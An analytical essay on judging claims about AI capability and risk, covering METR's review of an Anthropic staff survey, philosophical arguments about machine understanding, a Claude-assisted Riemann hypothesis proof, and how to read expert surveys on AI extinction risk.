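Developers who run out of unsaturated tests may turn to opinion instead. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

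The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer above the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

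METR found that this last statement was inaccurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. After the follow-ups, 15 people thought the chance was below 50%, and one hadn't answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

The wording of the answers is a more serious problem, because someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have had to choose "unlikely", just like someone who thought the chance was one in a million. All 16 could have given the lowest answer while believing that the risk was far too high to ignore. The question could show that staff thought the capability was probably absent, but ruling it out requires that they think it very unlikely. METR suggests adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

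The follow-ups could also have biased the result. Some of the 11 people who gave the lowest answer may also have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied more risk, so corrections could move the total in only one direction. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. It also criticised the framing of the survey, in which Anthropic told staff at the start that their answers would help to rule the next safety level in or out. In the table with the main question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

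A larger and better-worded poll would still depend on whether staff can judge such things. METR doubts they can, partly because programmers in its own trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's researchers know the work well, but some may have had little time with the new model, and they were predicting what it could do with tools that didn't exist yet. They also work for the company that wants to release it, which could lead them to underrate its abilities, though people who build a model may also overrate it.

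METR also objected that, even if the staff were right, a model that can't replace a researcher might still speed up research enormously, for example by running all the experiments while people choose the direction. Ruling out full automation therefore doesn't rule out the danger the threshold was meant to detect.

Critics of the process didn't necessarily disagree with the decision. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model at its existing safety level, but that its way of making such decisions was breaking down. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. That use came after the release, so Anthropic could not have considered it when making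 its decision in February.

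## Weighing philosophical arguments about understanding and intelligence

Tests, trials and staff surveys are meant to show what a model can do, but many people who argue about AI care more about whether a model understands what it is doing, or whether it is intelligent at all. They often support their answers with philosophy. Some of these arguments have consequences for what AI systems will be able to do. Others wouldn't change any prediction about a system's behaviour even if they were sound, so they can't show that AI is less useful or less dangerous than its scores suggest.

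### Evidence, words and the limits of behaviour

Suppose a model solves a set of logic puzzles, and three people deny that it can reason.

| Objection | What it disputes | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "It saw these puzzles in training" | The evidence | New puzzles |
| "It solves new puzzles, but reasoning means being able to justify each step" | The meaning of "reasoning" | Agreement on a definition, after which a test may help |
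| "It's only a program, so nothing it does could show that it reasons" | Whether behaviour can be evidence at all | A theory of what minds are, perhaps with facts about the model's internal workings |

A better test can answer only the objection about training. To find out which objection people are making, we can ask them to suppose that the model passes every fair test they can think of, on new problems, for years. If they would then accept that it reasons, they are disputing the evidence. If they wouldn't, both sides can describe the model without using the word "reason". If the descriptions match, the disagreement was about the word. An objector who still insists that the model lacks something no behaviour could reveal is disputing whether behaviour can be evidence.

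Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes a similar mixture in arguments about the Turing test. Some people think language models have passed it and therefore show signs of intelligence. Others agree that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and a third group denies that they have passed. Looking at the transcripts again could help resolve only the disagreement about whether the models passed.

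### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He proposed replacing it with a game. In the best-known form of the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

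Turing's main argument was that we judge whether other people think from what they say and do, so we should apply the same standard to machines. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In this version, if we had written to a pen-pal all our lives, we wouldn't need to meet them to infer that they had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote equally well.

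Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that interrogators in a 2025 experiment judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be. A strong objection to treating this as evidence of understanding is that people are easy to fool. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, persuaded some of its users that it understood them, and Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, use the term "Eliza effect" for our tendency to see understanding in anything that talks a little like us. The 73% figure supports this objection, because interrogators who preferred the machine to real people must have relied on misleading cues. Longer conversations with trained interrogators would be a better test.

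Passing the Turing test shows that a system can converse like a person under certain conditions. We can't infer the limits of what a system can do or understand from a failure, because, as Turing acknowledged, a machine might think very differently from a person.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle thought that even a perfect score on a test would not show understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but when people outside pass in questions written in Chinese, he uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for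 understanding.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But he would then have two sets of abilities that are barely connected. He could answer a question about a story in Chinese, yet have no idea what the story was about if asked in English. When he says in English that he doesn't understand, his answer may reflect only his English abilities.

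Searle's Chinese room example shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what its symbols mean. It doesn't settle whether the whole system understands. That question depends on what understanding is, and no test of the room's answers could help answer it.

Searle's conclusion is only about what a system understands. He assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the Chinese room is no reason to think AI can't replace Chinese-speaking call-centre staff. The argument also has no bearing on whether GPT-6 Astra can break into a browser.

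### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would pass any Turing test of that length, but Block thinks it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the conversations. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

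An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. If the judge could choose from just 1,000 sensible messages at each turn, 30 turns would allow 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answered that the machine only has to be conceivable, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence is *by definition* a capacity to behave in certain ways. He is right about the definition, but the size of the table matters when we weigh evidence. A real system that converses well for an hour can't be looking everything up, so its conversation is still some evidence of intelligence.

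Benchmarks, by contrast, have few, fixed items. A small file could hold every answer to GSM8K's test problems, so for a benchmark Block's worry is much the same as contamination. Evaluators can test for it with new problems.

Block limits what we can infer about a system's intelligence from conversation alone. Like Searle, he places no limit on what the system can do in the conversation he describes. He leaves open other ways to tell whether it is intelligent, since anyone who looked inside the machine would see the table.

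### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller tell a story that does predict a failure. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which, without ever seeing the things they refer to. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

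Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate by them. This conclusion is about the limits of what such a system can understand, unlike the prediction about the bear, which is about the limits of what it can do.

The prediction has turned out to be a poor guide to chatbots, which now give sensible advice about bears. One explanation is that the octopus had overheard only two people, while language models train on huge amounts of text, including many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. How people use these words reflects how the things behave, so a model may learn a good deal about the world from text.

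There are two ways to defend the argument, but each limits its use. A defender can say that the chatbot merely recombines advice from people who did understand. That may be true, but then the argument no longer gives a basis for predicting what a chatbot will fail to do. Or the defender can point out, correctly, that Bender and Koller were discussing systems trained on text alone, while developers now also use images and people's ratings of answers. The argument then doesn't apply to these newer systems.

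Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what people intend as it is trained to predict their words, especially if its developers also train it on which answers people prefer. This reply shows only that a lack of communicative intent doesn't safely follow from how a model was trained. Experiments on a given model's internal states are needed to find out whether it does represent people's intentions.

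### The two sides on language models

Mitchell and Krakauer describe how these arguments divided AI researchers. One side pointed to models' fluency and their scores on tests of language understanding, which sometimes equalled or exceeded people's. The other side replied that models have only words, so a model has only ever connected "tickle", for example, with other words, while a person knows what a tickle feels like.

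In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The other 49% disagreed. The question didn't include a definition of "non-trivial", so two researchers could agree on everything such a model would do and still give opposite answers.

Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding relies on concepts, or mental models of how things cause one another, which let people generalise from little data. They ask whether language models have something similar, which is partly a matter of evidence. They also ask whether statistical correlations on an enormous scale might produce abilities equivalent to understanding, and whether it would still make sense to call the correlations "shortcuts", which is largely a question about words. They suggest that such abilities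 might count as a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Their claim that models lacked robust abilities to generalise and reason was about systems such as GPT-3 and PaLM, so it isn't evidence about the models of 2026.

### "It just predicts the next word"

Grzankowski and three colleagues examine two arguments made by "deflationists", their term for people who deny that language models have any mental states. Two of the four work at Google, which sells such models, but readers can assess the paper's reasoning for themselves.

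One argument against attributing reasoning or beliefs to a model is that we don't need to, because it only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. This works only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one and is better, and often the two don't compete. We can explain why someone reached for an umbrella by describing their neurons, but it may still be true that they believed it was raining. Predicting the next word can also be a reasoning task, as when a model has to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise argue that the label "just next-token predictors" needs further justification.

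Knowing only that a model predicts the next token also doesn't let us judge whether it will succeed at a task, since a model that proves a theorem and one that botches simple addition are both predicting tokens. By contrast, the claim that a model can work out what other people believe predicts success on new stories about false beliefs, which makes it more informative but also easier to refute. Results on Ullman's altered stories were evidence against that claim, at least for the models of the time.

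Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument from mechanism sometimes works. A model trained on many descriptions of pain will produce such descriptions whether or not it feels any, so the output "that hurts" is weak evidence of experience. They are willing to attribute beliefs and desires to models in a minimal sense, meaning roughly that models have internal states that represent things and guide behaviour. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness. Someone who thinks beliefs involve more than such internal states may be using the word differently.

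The other deflationary argument is based on patchy failure. It holds that a model with an ability should succeed on every task that requires only that ability, so a model that fails on some of these tasks probably lacks the ability and succeeded on the rest in some other way. Grzankowski and colleagues think patchy failure is sometimes good evidence, but they give several reasons for caution. For example, models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry" because they receive text as tokens rather than individual letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

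People's mistakes are patchy too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some models gave it even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead. We don't conclude from the Moses question that people can't reason, so we shouldn't conclude from one such mistake that models can't. This reasoning doesn't extend to a model that makes such mistakes constantly, and Grzankowski and colleagues agree that a bad enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability.

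### When changing the criterion is fair

Defenders of AI often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. A sceptic says that machines will never pass some test, a machine passes it, and the sceptic decides that the test never measured intelligence. This can be dishonest, but a careful scientist might do the same after finding a fault in the test.

Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which researchers were justified in changing the criterion after a machine had succeeded. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of choosing the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" often gave away the right answer. When they removed these clues, BERT's accuracy fell to roughly that of guessing. The researchers had identified a specific fault in the old test, and BERT could have passed the new one.

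A new criterion is more likely to be meant to protect a conclusion if nobody can say what was wrong with the old one, if ordinary people would fail the new one too, or if the critic won't say in advance what a pass would show. A critic's confidence is also suspicious if it never changes. Suppose systems with a certain ability pass a test 90% of the time, and systems without it pass 60% of the time. The test is poor, but a pass still multiplies the odds that a system has the ability by 1.5. Passing five such tests would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, if the tests were independent. Tests of AI rarely are, so the true figure would usually be lower, but a critic who dismisses every pass as worthless is still wrong.

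People who claim success can move the goalposts too, by lowering the standard until existing systems meet it.

### The comment in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen et al., 2026), published in *Nature* in February, argues that it does. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, and his co-authors Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work on machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. All four are at the University of California San Diego.

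Johnson describes a view of general intelligence as breadth across many domains with real competence in each. Its proponents say general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike way of thinking, since no individual person is perfect or can do everything. They say it doesn't require a body that moves either, as the physicist Stephen Hawking showed. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we would need no more evidence than that to credit a person with general intelligence.

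Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short reply in *Nature*. In a post quoted in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro makes three different objections to claims like this one. The first is that they replace the original definition of general intelligence, which was about robustness, generalisation and reliability, with performance on benchmarks. Here a sceptic is making the charge of moving the goalposts. The second, an objection to the evidence, is that such claims rest on confusing benchmark scores with the ability to handle novelty. The third is that completely different processes can produce the same output, which is close to Block's point.

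On Johnson's account, the charge of redefinition is not quite fair, because Chen and colleagues do ask for "flexible, general competence". They differ from their critics mainly over whether exam results are good evidence of it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that benchmarks can often be gamed and that doing well on them is different from being flexible in the real world. This is the strongest objection to the *Nature* comment. A person who wins a gold medal in mathematics can almost certainly also follow a conversation, plan a trip and notice when a question makes no sense, but a model might have the first ability without the others. Testing models on unfamiliar tasks would help settle this. Astra's success on new ARC-AGI-3 games in September supports Chen and colleagues, though the games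 are much tidier than everyday life.

In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for their behaviour, whereas we can explain a language model's behaviour as the statistical prediction of tokens. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. But the mechanism of any machine that works as designed accounts for what it does, so no such machine could meet this standard, however well it performed. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people wouldn't meet it either. Vannacci could reply that people are intelligent by definition, because we formed the concept by observing them, but then the disagreement would be about what "intelligence" means.

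Other critics questioned the comment's assumptions. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's claim to functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of how it works rather than what it is made of. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which may not mean the same thing. Neither objection implies that a model will fail at any particular task.

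### The Riemann hypothesis and the self-driving car

The third tier became relevant sooner than many people expected. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It states that every zero of the zeta function, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed, is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2.

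Before asking what the proof shows about intelligence, we should ask whether it is correct. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. They checked that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly, and dozens of people confirmed that the code compiles. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several separate programs then checked the proof itself. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology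 also verified the proof on his own computer.

That is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. For that we mostly have the word of Alpöge, who wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that, according to him, he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. His employer had gone public that week and had a lot to gain from the story, but not all of his account flatters the company, since he credits himself with choosing the direction.

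The proof also shows that some questions about ability depend little on understanding. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it. We can still be confident that it is correct, even without knowing whether Claude understands it.

On 22 November, Elon Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis and didn't say which model he meant. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since we still don't have "level-5" autonomous driving, or driving without human help in all conditions. NDTV (2026) quotes him as saying that most 17-year-olds can learn to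 drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data, and that no robot comes close to an 8-year-old.

Whether LeCun's examples refute Musk depends on what "superintelligence" means. If it means outdoing people at almost everything, they are good counterexamples. If it means outdoing the best human experts in some important intellectual field, they are irrelevant, and the proof is good evidence that AI has reached it or, given Alpöge's part in the work, has at least come close. Musk didn't say which he meant. Chen and colleagues, however, had described a superhuman tier nine months earlier, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the sort of result that tier requires. They had also distinguished superintelligence from general intelligence, so on their view a machine that can't drive might still be generally intelligent.

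LeCun's comparison also holds machines to a higher standard than people, because level 5 requires driving safely in all conditions, which a 17-year-old with 20 hours of practice can't do. Users on X pointed out that driverless taxis already carry passengers, and that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of other experience. That experience doesn't close the gap in data. Seventeen years is about 149,000 hours, so even if every hour since birth counted as practice, a billion hours of data would be about 6,700 times as much. LeCun therefore has a good argument that people learn to drive from far less data, but a machine could learn inefficiently and still become better than any person.

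Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a claim that is easier to test than Musk's. He thinks that to surpass people in other fields, AI now needs specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation more than it needs greater intelligence. If he is right, robots should improve quickly once companies supply these. If robots still can't do what a child does after that, LeCun's view will seem much more plausible.

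LeCun didn't invent his criterion to avoid giving credit for the proof. In a 2022 essay that Mitchell and Krakauer quote, he and Jacob Browning had already argued that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence" and that such systems were "doomed to a shallow understanding". Claude was trained on more than text, so the proof doesn't strictly refute these claims. But anyone who used the essay to predict that chatbots would stay shallow should now say whether a system with a shallow understanding could have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If they think it could, they should also say what they expect such a system to be unable to do.

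## Reading surveys of AI experts

Unlike a quotation from Musk or LeCun, a survey can show how experts' opinions divide, but people usually quote a single number from it. To judge that number, a reader needs to know whom the researchers invited, who responded, the exact question, how many people answered that question, and what the summary left out.

### Etzioni's survey of AAAI fellows

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote an article for MIT Technology Review headed "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". The article disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and in particular its use of expert surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes one such survey, which went to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013.

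AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes Etzioni's own poll. The AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, sent it to 193 of its fellows, most of whom have done important work for a decade or more. Eighty (41%) answered. The only question was when we would achieve superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Nobody chose the next 10 years, six people (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat.

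Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Russell, an AI researcher, had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. They added that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Both headlines count the 54 people who chose "more than 25 years", who were most of the 74 who didn't expect superintelligence within 25 years and most of the 60 who expected it at some point. "Inevitable" overstates the result, because the four options didn't include "don't know", and someone who thought superintelligence slightly more likely than not would have had to pick a date.

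Dafoe and Russell had better evidence from Bostrom's survey, which did ask about outcomes. Among the 100 most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This figure needs the same scrutiny as Etzioni's, because "on balance bad" is much milder than a threat to humanity, and Dafoe and Russell don't mention how many of the 100 replied.

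Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also wrote that both sides agreed that scientists should assess the risk using data, that his article had offered "unique data on this topic", and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He left the other differences for time to settle and didn't address the objection that his question was about dates.

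That objection is correct. A 41% response rate is high for a survey of this kind, but even a 100% response couldn't have shown whether the fellows saw a threat, because the survey didn't ask. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), another survey from 2016, did. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction, and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good. Those answers don't fit Etzioni's headline, but they don't predict disaster either.

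### Where "half of AI researchers" came from

By 2023, people who wanted AI regulated were often citing a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. It was the 2022 round of a series that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. AI Impacts invited 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) answered.

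The "half" was the 48% of those who answered who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts had asked respondents in general to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

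AI Impacts also asked two questions specifically about extinction, each to a small random group. In one, 149 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the other, 162 people estimated the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI.

Critics have confused these questions, objecting that only 149 people answered the one behind the famous figure. AI Impacts showed each version of the extinction questions to only some respondents, so even there the small numbers don't mean that most people refused to answer. A random group of 149 has a standard error of about four percentage points for a share near 50%. That is a modest problem compared with the 3,533 people who never replied to the survey.

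The popular version of the claim also turns 48% of respondents into half of all AI researchers, leaves out the assumption that the machines will exist, and treats "extremely bad" as if it meant only extinction. An accurate version would read, "In a 2022 survey of machine-learning authors, 17% of those invited responded. Of those respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would, if built, be extremely bad for humanity."

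### How much non-response could change the figure

Call a researcher "worried" if they would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If worried researchers were k times as likely as the others to answer, and a share s of the respondents were worried, then the share of everyone invited who were worried is

w = s / (s + k(1 − s))

With s = 0.48 and k = 3, w is 0.48 / (0.48 + 1.56), or about 24%. About 1,005 of the 4,271 people would then have been worried, and 354 of them (35%) would have answered, along with 384 of the other 3,266 (12%). Both response rates are possible, and the answers add up to the 738 that AI Impacts received.

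| Worried researchers' likelihood of answering, compared with others | Worried share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| One third as likely | 73% |
| Equally likely | 48% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 38% |
| Twice as likely | 32% |
| Three times as likely | 24% |

If we assume nothing about who replies, the 2022 answers show only that between 8% and 91% of those invited were worried. The lower figure assumes that none of the people who didn't reply were worried, and the higher one assumes that they all were. A higher response rate would narrow that range, but accuracy depends more on whether people's views affected their decision to reply. A survey that 90% of people ignored because they were busy can be more accurate than one that 40% refused to answer in protest.

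The 17% response rate is low, but to show that the 48% figure is too high, a critic also needs a reason to think that worried people were more likely to answer, and some idea of how much more likely.

### AI Impacts' defence of its method

Katja Grace, in *FAQ* (2025), argues that the difference can't have been large. Most of her figures come from the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders, which should bring in people with no special interest in the subject.

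About 95% of those who answered any question reached the final page of the survey, and nearly everyone answered some version of the questions on extinction. If unworried researchers had found these questions absurd and left, more people would have dropped out at that point.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had discussed the topic a few times at most, so it is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents described the topic as a particular interest. Even if all of them had given a probability of at least 10%, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so only from 48% to about 42%.

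She also considers people who refuse because they dislike surveys of this kind. A tiny informal poll suggested they might be a tenth of those who don't reply. If so, and if none of them were worried, they would have made up about 8% of everyone invited in 2022. The true share would then be 48% of the remaining 92%, or 44%.

This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the median of 5%, and it makes a threefold difference in response rates hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. People who have rarely thought about AI risk may still differ in how readily they answer emails about the future and how readily they imagine catastrophes. The comparison also concerns the median, whereas the public claim is about the share of people above 10%. That share, 48%, could be several points too high without changing the median.

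Non-response can also make survey results understate concern. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to answer the 2023 survey, and the median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher among those who did. Women were also less likely to answer, but they tended to expect less extreme outcomes of both kinds.

### The critics in *Scientific American*

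Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections to the 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Refusals like his could bias AI Impacts' results, but Grace reports that only about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, which limits how large his group can be. Most of them probably leave before the page that mentions extinction. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If everyone who looked and left had given a lower chance, the 51% would fall to about 43% of those who opened the survey.

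Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but regretted it. He complained that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI would be capable of, or when. A higher response rate wouldn't make the answers clearer. If two people both write "10%", one may be imagining a terrorist with a virus and the other a machine that seizes power, and these call for different policies. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before giving a number.

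Grace accepts that the numbers are rough. She thinks they are still worth having because people often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the surveys refute that. This is a sound use of the numbers, and it doesn't require them to be accurate forecasts. A government that used 5% or 10% to calculate how much to spend on safety would need them to be accurate.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to AI Impacts' choice of venues, which left out the main AI ethics conferences. Authors at those conferences may well think other harms more pressing. Mitchell had ignored her own invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking for work, and she suspects that busy senior people do this more than junior ones. AI Impacts is partly funded by organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that prioritises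 AI's existential risks. The funding may help explain why the survey asks so much about extinction, though it doesn't show that any answer is wrong.

### What the newest survey adds

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

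The doubling of the median may be less dramatic than it looks. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other as soon as slightly more than half of the answers are 10% or higher. A few people in every hundred answering differently could be enough to cause that. The mean is higher than the median because some respondents gave very high probabilities. A writer can truthfully make the same results sound alarming by quoting 18.3%, or reassuring by reporting that nearly half of respondents gave less than 10%.

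Even AI Impacts' own description of the survey needs checking. Its page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but further down lists AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

People soon dropped details when they repeated the results. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Respondents gave that 10% to extinction *or* permanent disempowerment, and the survey doesn't show how they would have split it between the two. Headlines about the 2023 round had made a similar change. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out disempowerment and also presented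 a median as the researchers' shared view, although most of them gave some other number.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. He warns that their answers aren't independent judgements and probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts. Anyone who cites the models' 10% to support the researchers' 10% may be counting the same survey twice.

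The survey also asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and 34% said faster, 34% slower, and 29% about the same. It therefore doesn't show that researchers want either a slowdown or a speed-up, although 72% wanted more research on AI safety. The survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. The answers are also almost two years old, so they don't cover researchers' views on the models and accidents of 2026.

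### Different questions about catastrophe

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

This repeats Etzioni's mistake with a different question. A homeowner might think there is a 10% chance that her house will flood one day, yet answer "my job" when asked what worries her most. The UCL result is good evidence that extinction is rarely researchers' main worry, and AI Impacts' data are consistent with this. In its newest round, 83% of respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. But neither result shows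 that researchers consider extinction very unlikely. Grace adds that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, so critics who reject AI Impacts' figures because of non-response can't consistently rely on UCL's.

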